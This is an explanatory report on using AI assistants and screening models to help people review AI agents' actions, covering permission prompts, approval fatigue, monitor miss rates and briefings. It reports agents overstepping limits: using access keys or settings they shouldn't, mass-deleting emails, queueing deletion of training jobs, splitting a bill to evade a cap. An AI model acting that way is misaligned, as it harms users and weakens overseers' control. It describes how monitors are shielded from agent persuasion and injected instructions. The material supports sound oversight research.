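# AI assistance for people who review the actions of AI agents

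## What reviewing an agent involves and where AI can help

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can make a mistake that deletes a file or sends an email before anyone reads about it, so organisations that use agents ask people to check them. The reviewer is the person who judges an agent's plan, action or finished work. Agents take more actions than a reviewer can check unaided, so developers have begun to give reviewers a second AI system, the assistant, to help. The assistant and the agent have separate jobs, though both may run on the same underlying model.

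### From instruction to result

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which the AI developer published in April 2026, describes the agent's work as a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. The example there is an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. With a few steps added, the run might go like this:

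1. The agent reads photos of the receipts and copies out vendors and amounts.
2. It sorts the expenses into categories.
3. It submits them through the company's expense system, which rejects the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap.
4. It opens the expense policy on the company's shared drive to find out what the cap is.
5. It submits the hotel bill again, in a form that the system accepts.
6. It emails a summary to the employee's manager.

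Nobody specified this sequence in advance; the agent took steps 4 and 5 only because of what happened at step 3. Before each step there is a decision point, when someone could still allow, change or stop what the agent does next. Some decision points matter far more than others, because reading photos affects nobody, while steps 3, 5 and 6 put claims and messages in front of other people. Step 5 is the most worrying. The agent may have found an exemption in the policy and cited it, or it may have split one bill into two, each under the cap, which most employers would regard as a false claim.

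### Three moments for review

The reviewer can step in before the agent starts by reading its plan. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode that lists the intended steps so that the user can edit and approve them all at once. Anthropic reports that users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Corrections take little work at this stage. But the plan for the expense claim would not have included splitting a bill, because the agent had not yet run into the cap.

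During the run, the reviewer can judge single actions, usually through permission prompts, which are requests to allow or deny an action before it runs. Anthropic's users can choose which actions always go ahead, which need approval and which the software blocks. A prompt at step 5 would come in time to prevent the false claim if the reviewer gave it some thought. But Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to prompts when a task has dozens of actions, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even an attentive reviewer might see only a request to submit two hotel expenses, which looks ordinary to anyone who missed the earlier rejection.

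After the agent finishes, the reviewer has its work and the action log, which records what the agent did, saw and wrote. The evidence is complete and includes the rejection, but the claim is already in the system and the manager already has the email.

In practice, people seem to oversee agents mainly before and after they run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, in July and August 2025. The developers talked most about reviewing finished code. Many also set limits on the agent and drafted plans with it beforehand, but they rarely watched it run. The researchers suspect this is because developers split their work into small tasks, which left little to watch. If so, this habit will work poorly once people hand over longer tasks. Some developers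 also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did, an assumption that fails in the expense example.

AI can help at any of these moments. A screening model checks each action first and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. In the expense run, it might allow the reading and sorting and hold step 5. A briefing is the information a reviewer sees at a decision point. An AI-written briefing for step 5 could mention that the system had just rejected the same bill and that the two new entries add up to the old amount. A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work and reports them to a person. It can check the plan before the run or the claim after it. An assistant can search the action log, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent changed any amounts doesn't have to read the whole log.

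### How to measure the help

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad and 950 acceptable. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Who judges | Bad actions stopped (catch rate) | Acceptable actions stopped (false alarm rate) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 30 of 50 (60%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 88.5% |
| Assistant alone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 57 of 950 (6%) | 92.8% |
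| Reviewer with assistant | 40 of 50 (80%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 95.2% |
| Nobody; every action runs | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 95.0% |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer or model stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. The last row shows why judging a review requires both rates. When bad actions are rare, approving everything gets 95% of judgements right but stops no bad actions.

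In the third row, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. This standard is hard to meet, because a reviewer who improved from 60% to 68% with help would have gained a lot but would still do worse than the assistant alone.

Two further measures depend on who was right in each case. The assistant in the table is wrong 72 times, counting the 15 bad actions it misses and the 57 acceptable ones it flags. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong; suppose the reviewer does so in 36 of those 72 cases. Under-reliance means ignoring the assistant when it is right; suppose this happens in 12 of the other 928. Together these are the pair's 48 errors. Reviewers need to doubt the assistant selectively, because a general warning to distrust it, meant to reduce over-reliance, could easily backfire. If under-reliance rose from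 about 1% to 6%, it would add some 44 errors, more than the 36 caused by over-reliance. The errors also differ in severity, since a needless delay is usually less harmful than a false claim.

### Where the idea came from

People working in aviation and process control faced these problems decades ago. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (over-reliance) from disuse (neglecting a machine that could help). They wrote that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the dangerous condition was. The invented assistant above has this problem. Its false alarm rate is only 6%, but 57 of its 92 warnings are false, so a reviewer might understandably start to ignore them.

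Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a psychological side of misuse. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who watched the instruments without its help did better at monitoring than those who had it.

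*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definitions of the two forms these errors take. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow the aid's advice. A reviewer who never looks at step 5 because the screening model let it pass has made an omission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found that correct advice cut participants' errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

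The second line of work began with the training of AI systems, which often depends on people rating the systems' outputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system to meet goals that are impractical to check often. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot that has to meet these goals without constant evaluation. Later proposals had AI do part of the checking, for example by acting as a critic or by debating another AI in front of a human judge.

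Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to strengthen people's ability to judge AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that the older name, "scalable oversight", could also refer to spreading oversight over a large number of cases. The laboratory's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for human feedback on an AI's output to be as good as if the person understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. AI might bring a person nearer to that by pointing out flaws. For example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a legal contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. Any flaw that the second AI overlooks would still be hard to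 find.

### Early and recent experiments

For some years there were many more proposals than experiments. In November 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic, tested a very simple version: whether people answered hard questions better with a chat assistant that often made mistakes. It used a design called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. One set of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, came largely from practice tests for specialised exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. They could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation when they suspected an answer was fabricated.

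On MMLU, participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, whose own best score was 65.6%. On QuALITY, they averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which scored 66.9% by itself. Both tasks showed complementarity, with participants and the assistant together scoring almost 10 points higher than the assistant alone.

I would be wary of building much on it, a cautious reader might say, and there are good grounds for that.

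The averages cover four people per task, because the researchers dropped one participant from each group of five who, without help, scored far above the others and above the model. This suits the study's design, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which reviewers of live agents do not. On MMLU, confidence rose along with accuracy, from 54% to 80%, but participants became overconfident. When the group's pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept plausible false claims that they had little means of checking.

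A later and much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Unaided committees of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 78.0% right, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only the committees got right. Pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini would have helped less, because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

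There was plenty of room for improvement, but the assistance mostly did not provide it. One form showed raters three candidate answers with short reasons. The other split the question into parts and filled in the answers that the model was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first form and 64.5% with the second. On the items that the model got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first form and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. The catch rate for agents' detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first form and 84.9% with the second, while judgements of safe plans improved. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the changes, but over-reliance would produce this pattern. Participants in Anthropic's 2022 study could cross-examine their assistant, whereas these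 raters mostly looked over answers they were given, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

### Accuracy and control

Anyone who gives a reviewer an assistant has to ask whether it makes the reviewer more accurate and whether the decision remains the reviewer's own. Accuracy can improve even if the reviewer no longer makes the decision. If the reviewer in the table copied the assistant every time without thinking, the catch rate would rise from 60% to 70% and the false alarm rate would fall from 10% to 6%, but the reviewer would contribute nothing.

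People disagree about whether that would matter. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argue that people must stay involved however capable AI becomes, because an action accords with human values only if people would endorse it. A commenter replied that an AI able to predict a human committee's verdict could use the prediction, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. This would work only if the AI's predictions were accurate, and the models that Shi and colleagues tested were wrong on about one item in eight where unaided people were right. A reviewer who only copies assistants like these fails to make corrections that the review needed.

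## Choosing which actions a person should see

An organisation that runs AI agents can divide decisions about their actions between people and software in four main ways. It can ask a person for permission before every action. It can set rules in advance that always allow certain kinds of action and always block others. It can use a model to check each action and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Or it can have people review everything at first and loosen the review as the agent proves reliable. Real systems usually combine these methods, and the combinations differ mostly in how much they depend on a person's attention.

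### How the arrangements work

Standing rules usually sort actions by type. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit lasts until the session ends, while approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for that project or command. But a rule written for one action may also cover a worse one. For example, a developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later run a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy therefore looks for suspicious commands even among those the developer has already approved, and can ask for approval again.

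At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou built a simple screening model. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over the messaging service Slack. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic released a similar feature, as Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, recounts. That feature is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts with a screening model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the steps:

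1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Everything else goes to the screening model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action at more length and either releases it or confirms the block.
4. The agent receives the block with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

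Zhou's version left the sensitive decisions to a person. Auto mode makes nearly all of them itself, so the user sees very few.

The screening model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the screening model into approving something. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, because a web page or file might contain an attacker's hidden instructions. Adding the explanations and results back made the screening model worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

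Leaving out the results can remove information that a screening model needs. In the expense example, the agent submitted a hotel bill again after the company's system had rejected it. The rejection is a result, so a screening model of this kind would receive only the two submissions of the same bill, in different forms.

### When to stop and ask

IMDA recommends that organisations require human approval in four kinds of situation:

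- **High stakes:** the agent wants to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as medicine or law, or do something that could create legal liability.
- **Irreversible:** it is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual:** it opens a database outside its normal work, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the typical one.
- **User-defined:** it has reached a limit that the user set, such as a maximum price for purchases.

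In the expense run, the email to the manager is irreversible. Submitting the hotel bill again is unusual, and it is high stakes because a false claim could get the employee into trouble. An employee who wanted to see every claim above $500 could add that as a personal limit. Reading the receipts and the expense policy meets none of the four criteria, so the agent could do it without showing the employee.

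Some of these triggers are much easier to automate than others. A fixed rule can hold every email for review. Recognising that a second hotel claim is odd requires a model or a person with access to what came before it, and if the screening model misses the claim, nobody is asked to review it.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose Singapore Consensus report had more than 100 contributors, repeat the four triggers and argue that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex sequences. They also describe an option between asking for approval and letting the agent act unsupervised, in which the user watches the agent work. OpenAI's agent Operator requires this on sensitive sites such as email. It also asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks altogether.

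### People against a screening model

The best evidence on how well people answer permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the experiment behind the decision.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The change was planted, and approving the command did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the screening model stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

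Anthropic also reports that the model stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the model allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 937 − 800 = 137 commands, and neither stopped 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Model stopped it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

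If either the person or the model could stop an action, together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to every prompt would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. This difference suggests that these commands were also harder for people to recognise.

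The order of decisions matters even more. If the model had passed its 937 suspect commands to the testers to decide, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 and the catch rate would have fallen to 13.0%. People who see only a few prompts, each with a warning, would probably check more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester received only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that difference between testers, rather than fatigue, explains some of the drop.

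Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but don't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The plan rejections show that users don't approve everything they see, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it seems dangerous.

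Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Staff at an organisation that relies on prompts may therefore see fewer of them than the organisation expects.

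The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and developers are likely to look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The testers also saw only a bare prompt, with no briefing to explain what the command would do. Even so, the gap is so large that these limits probably affect its size more than its direction.

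Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### The screening model's own mistakes

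The experiment scored only dangerous commands, so it cannot give a false alarm rate. A model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for the company's employees. The quick yes-or-no check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the longer reasoning cleared most of those.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A model with that rate would wrongly block about 40 acceptable actions, and if it caught 83% of the dangerous ones, it would correctly block about 8. Five out of six blocks would then be false alarms. In auto mode, the agent only has to try again after most of these. If all the blocked actions went to a person instead, the person would get about 48 prompts rather than 10,000,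 but would soon learn that the warnings were usually wrong.

For the same reason, a large number of blocks is poor evidence that a screening model is useful. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, and Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the model was useful. But a 0.4% false alarm rate would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 25 actions each, even if none of the actions were dangerous. To tell whether the model is useful, someone has to check whether the actions it blocked were dangerous.

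The 83% in the example comes from the same earlier tests, in which the model missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, 17% is a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

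People could help most with this kind of mistake, because users know what they meant. The 1,053 testers didn't have this advantage because the work wasn't theirs. The 6 extra mistakes they caught may therefore understate how many more a real user would catch, at least on questions of consent.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the model missed 12% of them. In response, Anthropic gave the model more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and it then missed 7%. The attacks were designed to find the model's weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of how often it would miss attacks in ordinary work.

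Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some customers do. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks every command by hand when working directly on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples can't show how common such habits are. But they kept a person involved in situations that closely match the official triggers.

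### Letting people write the rules

Standing rules seem to be a way to avoid approval fatigue, since people could make a few decisions carefully in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Yan (2026), tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

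One group of participants approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the last group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

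| | Approved every action | Model screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted catch rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than the screening group's. The second gap was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

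The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt, where they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The categories were too broad for some decisions, since a rule against spending would also have blocked the requested ride to the airport. That doesn't explain the results for private information, where every action was unrequested. "Never" would have blocked all of them without interfering with the tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

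The reason they approved so many is less clear. The 67% covers only actions under "ask" rules, and the people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", which would exclude them from the count. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that the dangerous part was already under control. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, even though their protection differed.

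The assignment to groups was also flawed. It was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group only. The gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random, but only 16 of them were in the rule-writing group.

In the screening group, the model passed ten actions to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Software that blocked all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three necessary ones. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter, though the simulated day involved only about two minutes' work, which may be too short to tire anyone.

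People asked to approve every action in Yan's study stopped 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands. But the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what the agent would do, including the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in a run of ordinary ones. However, some of Yan's unrequested actions were ones a person might reasonably welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always a mistake, whereas approving Anthropic's planted commands was.

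### Sorting that helped

In a much larger example from medicine, AI directed radiologists' attention, and they did well. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined how many radiologists read it, usually one for lower-risk images and two for the highest-risk ones.

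Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not give more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

Unlike auto mode, this software left every image for a radiologist to look at, and its sorting only decided which ones got a second look. The radiologists were specialists searching for one kind of problem, in work they do every day, whereas a developer who gets a permission prompt is usually in the middle of something else. The trial tested sorting and marking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

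The trial suggests that a screening model for agents could decide how much attention each action gets, for example by sending the riskiest to two reviewers, rather than only choosing whether to interrupt someone or let the action run. But this evidence is indirect. Most companies would need far more trained reviewers than they have now to review every action.

### Loosening review as the record grows

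A person who checks every action also produces evidence about whether checking is still necessary. Bengio and colleagues recommend using that evidence to give an agent autonomy based on its demonstrated performance.

Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a visit to a doctor, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. It can prescribe only treatments for the skin's surface, and anything else goes to a clinician, so the pilot also includes a standing rule. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

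- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

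Becker's Hospital Review reported that sampling in the last stage would be weekly. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company can't loosen the review on its own, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol.

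A 95% agreement threshold still allows five disagreements in 100 patients. Another company in Utah, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, because a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may go along with it when it is wrong.

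Seeing no serious reactions in 100 patients also doesn't rule out rare harm. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Seeing none in 500 patients rules out rates above about 0.6% with the same confidence. Checking a 10% sample is even less reliable for finding individual errors. If five prescriptions in a month were bad, there would be a 59% chance that the sample contained none of them.

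This may be acceptable for acne, because the treatments are low-risk and the patient can stop using them, so a review a week later can still do some good. It would be a poor model for an agent that deletes files, because reviewing a sample afterward could only show what had been lost. Loosening review can also take longer than planned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes five months of results from the state's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI refills prescriptions. The pilot was still in its first phase at the time, and doctors were still reviewing the AI's work.

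Coding agents pose a further problem because their work varies much more than acne prescriptions do. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. A reviewer could have learned almost nothing about that risk from thousands of earlier successful file edits. It seems safer to loosen review for one kind of action at a time, and to tighten it again when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the earlier record came from a different model.

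### What it costs to ask

Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, the cost of the review and the chance that the reviewer notices a problem. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, and a review costs $3, including the interruption. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's testers, and the other figures are invented.

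| Reviewer | Catch rate | Expected loss avoided | After the $3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | $8.50 | $5.50 gained |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.50 lost |

The review breaks even at a catch rate of 6%, so the same prompt can be worth showing in the morning but not in the afternoon if the reviewer's catch rate falls below 6% during the day.

A check costs more than the time a reviewer spends looking at the action. People in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each action, which costs about 20 cents at $90 an hour. That figure could suggest that $3 is too high and that even a 5% catch rate justifies a check. But it leaves out the time the agent spends waiting, the time the reviewer needs to get back to other work, and the attention that earlier prompts use up. Suppose that, after 50 minor prompts, the agent proposes an action with a 1 in 100 chance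 of the same loss, for an expected loss of $500. A fresh reviewer's check would be worth $85 and a tired one's $25. If the minor prompts caused the whole decline, they reduced the value of that check by $60.

If a screening model stops 89% of bad actions before anyone sees them, the expected loss on the original action falls from $50 to about $5.50. The testers stopped only 5% of the bad actions the model missed, so showing people everything the model allowed would save about 28 cents per action, at a cost of $3.

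The same weak check behind the same screening model would be worth its $3 cost if the possible loss were $5 million rather than $50,000, because it would save about $28. This supports the official advice to keep asking people about high-stakes actions even when a model screens everything. A better catch rate could also make the check worthwhile for the smaller risk. Without a screening model, a reviewer who caught 60% of bad actions, as Yan's participants did when they read plain descriptions of every action, would save $30 on the original $50 risk.

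## Explaining the context of a decision to the reviewer

A reviewer can't judge an action without knowing what it will do and why the agent chose it. The permission prompts that Anthropic's testers answered showed only a command, and few people will judge a command well if they don't understand it.

### One action, with and without a briefing

Take an invented case. The finance manager of a small company asks an agent to give the company's outside accountant read-only access to its cloud computing bills. The agent tries a role (a ready-made set of permissions) named `billing-viewer`. The cloud service refuses, because the account's owner has never switched on billing access for outsiders. The agent picks another role, and the finance manager sees this:

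```
Allow this command?
assign-role --user outside-accountant --role finance-admin
[Allow]  [Deny]
```

If the manager clicks "Allow", the accountant will be able to delete the customer database. An engineer created the `finance-admin` role years ago, during a move between systems, and gave it full control of the account. The command looks fine because it names the right person and the role sounds related to finance.

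Real agents take similar shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that use access keys they shouldn't, or change settings they weren't supposed to change, in order to finish difficult tasks. Its author expects less of this in ordinary coding work where a person is closely involved.

A briefing for the same action could look like this:

| Item | What the finance manager reads |
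|---|---|
| Mismatch | You asked for read-only access to bills. This role gives full control of the account. |
| Action | Give the outside accountant the role `finance-admin`. |
| Request | "Give our accountant read-only access to the cloud bills." (you, 9:12) |
| What will change | The accountant will be able to view, change and delete everything in the account, including customer data, and to add other users. |
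| Can it be undone? | You can remove the role at any time. That won't restore anything the accountant has deleted, or remove users they have added. |
| Assumption | The agent took `finance-admin` to cover only financial matters. It did not check the role's permissions. |
| Alternatives | `billing-viewer` allows viewing bills only. The service refused it at 9:14 because the account's owner has not switched on billing access for outsiders. The agent could also ask you to download the bills and send them. |
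| Unknown | Whether the owner is willing to switch that access on. |

### Why each item is there

The action and its effects need separate lines because the command contains only the action. The effects also need the right level of detail. A full, accurate list of the role's permissions might run to hundreds of entries, and the manager would learn less from it than from the words "everything in the account". *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if one formula fills 500 cells, the user should see the formula and an explanation of it rather than 500 highlighted cells.

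The briefing should quote the person's request from the action log, because an agent can lose track of its instructions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A briefing based on that agent's memory would have omitted the instruction and compared the deletions with the wrong request.

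Reversibility is easy to overstate. The manager can take the role away in seconds, but answering only "yes, reversible" would be misleading, because the consequences of granting the role may be harder to undo.

The briefing should include the agent's assumptions because the reviewer is unlikely to find them elsewhere. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents analyse data, points out that people rarely ask for or record the beliefs behind an agent's choices, and that users may expect an agent to hold different beliefs from the ones it actually holds. Knowing how people behave may not help the reviewer much in guessing those beliefs. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents a stated view against immigration before an analysis. The agents' estimates hardly moved, and the analytical decisions the agents changed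 were different from those that human researchers with such views tend to change.

Listing the alternatives makes it easier to refuse. A manager who sees only "Allow" and "Deny" may think that denying means the accountant gets nothing. In this case the alternatives also show the earlier refusal, which is the best clue that something has gone wrong. Listing the unknowns helps the manager see whom to ask next, and makes the manager less likely to assume that a well-written briefing is complete.

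Some dangers don't show up in any single action. Huang argues that people authorise individual operations while the harm appears in the outcome, so a record might contain 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. If the agent had asked for the same powers in ten small grants, each briefing would have looked harmless unless it also listed what the accountant could already do.

The briefing above is about 150 words and takes a little under 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, while Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. Reviewers are unlikely to read 40 of these a day carefully. It makes more sense to keep full briefings for actions that a rule or a screening model has already held back, and to put the mismatch first for people who stop after one line.

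### Approving a plan or taking part in the work

Reviewing the agent's plan beforehand wouldn't have helped the finance manager. As with the expense claim, the plan would have been sound. It would have called for read-only billing access, and the agent went wrong only after the cloud service refused the first role.

Several research tools let people edit an agent's plan before it starts. Sabouri and colleagues describe two of them. Cocoa, from 2024, shows the plan as a list of steps that the user can reorder, rewrite or delete. Magentic-UI, from 2025, lets the user edit a plain-language plan before and during the run. Editing gives people influence over strategy, and users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But editing only helps if users notice what is wrong with a plan. A 2025 study by He and colleagues, also cited by Sabouri and colleagues, found that plausible but flawed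 plans easily misled users.

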